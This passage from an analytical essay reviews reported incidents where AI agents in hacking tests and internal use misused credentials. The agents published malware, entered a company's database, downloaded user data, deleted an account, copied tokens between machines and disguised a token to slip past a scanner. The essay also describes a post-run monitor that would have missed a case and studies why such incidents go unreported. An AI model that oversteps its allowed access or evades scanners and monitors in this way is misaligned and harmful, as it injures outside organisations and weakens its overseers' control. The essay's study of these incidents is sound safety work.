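After OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic searched its own records for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three incidents across six of 141,006 runs. A later assessment by Anthropic (2026) added a fourth, from January, which the first search had missed. All four occurred in hacking tests built by Irregular. The prompts told the agents that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access.

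OpenAI disclosed several smaller cases. One occurred in another of Irregular's tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) and *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describe the others, which occurred during internal use. The table covers the cases from both companies that involved credentials.

| Agent | Credentials | How far it got | What ended it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
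| Claude Mythos 5 | Captured a security company's credentials | Published malware and entered the company's live database | The session timed out |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Extracted credentials from a real company | Downloaded user data and, in one run, deleted an account | The company's system stopped responding, in the run Anthropic studied most closely |
| Anthropic research model | Used access tokens and passwords | Entered outsiders' machines and cloud accounts | The agent recognised a real company and stopped |
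| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Found a password in a file | Gained administrator access and further credentials | The token budget ran out |
| OpenAI model in Irregular's test | Found and used a website's credentials | Operated the site | Not stated |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, internal use | Copied stored tokens to another machine | Restarted a job that had lacked access | Not stated |
| OpenAI long-running model | Disguised a token to get it past a scanner | Not stated | Not stated |

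Neither company counts stages, but Anthropic's timelines show how long some of these chains were. By action 69, Mythos 5 had decided to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the registry programmers use to install most Python software. It needed an account, which required an email address, and many email providers required a phone number. The agent couldn't find a free number or get money to pay for one, but it eventually found an email provider that required neither. It published the package at around action 1,400.

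Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and one of them, a security company's scanner, leaked the credentials that the agent used to enter the database. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but the agent already had the credentials by then. This run is strong evidence against premise 4 for errors that an agent can see. The agent took more than a thousand actions between the plan and its first success, and none of the refusals in between ended the attempt.

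Opus 4.7's record shows that an agent can fail at a sanctioned task and still succeed at a forbidden one. In the run that Anthropic examined most closely, the agent attacked its assigned target for about 1,800 actions without finding the flag. It then came across a real company with nearly the same name, which was easier to break into than the test target, and within 45 actions it was downloading the email addresses of all the company's users.

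The early version of Opus 4.6 began its intrusion because of an error. It accidentally cut off its assigned target by giving the target a network address that another machine was using, which made the task impossible. It tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so did not work, and seven later attempts also failed. A more reliable agent might not have looked for another target.

The research model stopped its attack because it noticed a real company's name and declared the company out of bounds, not because it lacked the ability to continue. It had already broken into several outside systems. When Anthropic replayed the run from the moment the model noticed the name, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays. The original stop may therefore have been luck, and the attack would probably have gone further in most repetitions.

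Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that anyone at a victim organisation noticed any of the four incidents in time to stop it. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations in the July disclosure, and neither had detected anything. Anthropic found no sign that its agents had tried to conceal evidence, so at least in these cases, they were unlikely to be noticed even without hiding their activity.

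An agent may get past a monitor without trying to. Anthropic tested new monitors that read an agent's reasoning after a run and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 case. The agent had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to judge that no real harm was occurring. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block actions, reliably caught this behaviour.

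OpenAI's internal cases involved fewer stages, but they arose in work unrelated to hacking. In one, a user had asked GPT-5.6 Sol to keep a data-processing job running. When the job could not read its files, the agent searched hidden credential stores on one machine and copied what it found to another. This was credential abuse by the owner's standard, and it took few stages because the agent could already access the tokens.

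The long-running model was more persistent. It was trying to view other systems' private solutions to a problem, and when a scanner blocked its token, it altered the token's appearance and told the user why. OpenAI paused access to the model after this and similar incidents and built a better monitoring system. OpenAI tested the system by replaying earlier tasks in which the model had misbehaved. In one replay, the model without good reason entered other machines that its user controlled, and tried but failed to reach other employees' machines. The new safeguards missed this, but OpenAI judged it low severity and then restored limited access.

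Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the NCSC, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that the common failure in the summer's test incidents was that nobody was monitoring the agents. These cases therefore provide little evidence about how often an agent would fail under close monitoring.

### METR's catalogue of 44 incidents

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026) is a larger collection that might show whether these cases are typical. It lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR took 18 from its own tests and 24 from public documents (21 from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post), and companies shared the other two anonymously.

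METR scores each incident for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception (what it did to avoid detection). In 25 incidents the agent did both, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring, if applied, could have caught every incident.

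This supports premise 5 where monitoring exists. But the scores don't show which incidents involved credentials, how many stages an agent completed, or what ended the attempt, and many public descriptions are too brief to supply these details. The catalogue therefore can't provide a success rate for multi-step credential abuse.

### Which attempts become known

Even complete descriptions would not give a success rate, because successes and failures have different chances of becoming public. Let *q* be the true share of attempts that succeed, *a* the chance that a success becomes known, and *b* the chance that a failure does. Among the known attempts, the odds of success are

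(*q* / (1 − *q*)) × (*a* / *b*).

Suppose 10% of attempts succeed. If successes are a quarter as likely as failures to become known, about 3% of known attempts will be successes. If they are five times as likely, 36% will be.

Failures can be easier to notice than successes because they leave behind refused requests, suspended accounts and people who became suspicious. AISI discovered its incident because an agent chose a conspicuous way around a barrier. An agent that quietly used a valid credential might not have triggered an alert. Similarly, METR found that no agent erased its logs, but an agent that did so successfully would be unlikely to appear in the catalogue. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to catch or report.

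Publicity favors successful attempts. An agent that enters a stranger's database makes news, but one that tries a key once, gets refused and returns to its task usually doesn't. METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own tests but included only those it thought most interesting, and it says there were probably other attempts that failed. Tests with striking results also attract more attention than tests in which an agent gets stuck.

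An organisation's definition of an incident can have the same effect. All seven runs in Anthropic's four incidents gained access to outside systems, but Anthropic was looking for runs that had done so, so an agent that tried and failed would not have counted. AISI counted unsanctioned actions whether or not they worked. In the runs that Anthropic describes in detail, its agents did no better than AISI's on the stricter test of getting the flag. The difference between seven successes out of seven and none out of nine therefore reflects how the organisations counted more than how the agents performed.

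Searching every transcript avoids some of these problems because it doesn't depend on a victim or a security alert. After finding its fourth incident, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as severe. But the first stage of the scan looked for signs of internet access, so it could have missed an agent that misused a credential without leaving a company's own network. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to track incidents systematically and to have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. To estimate how often agents succeed, companies would also need to record minor attempts that failed.
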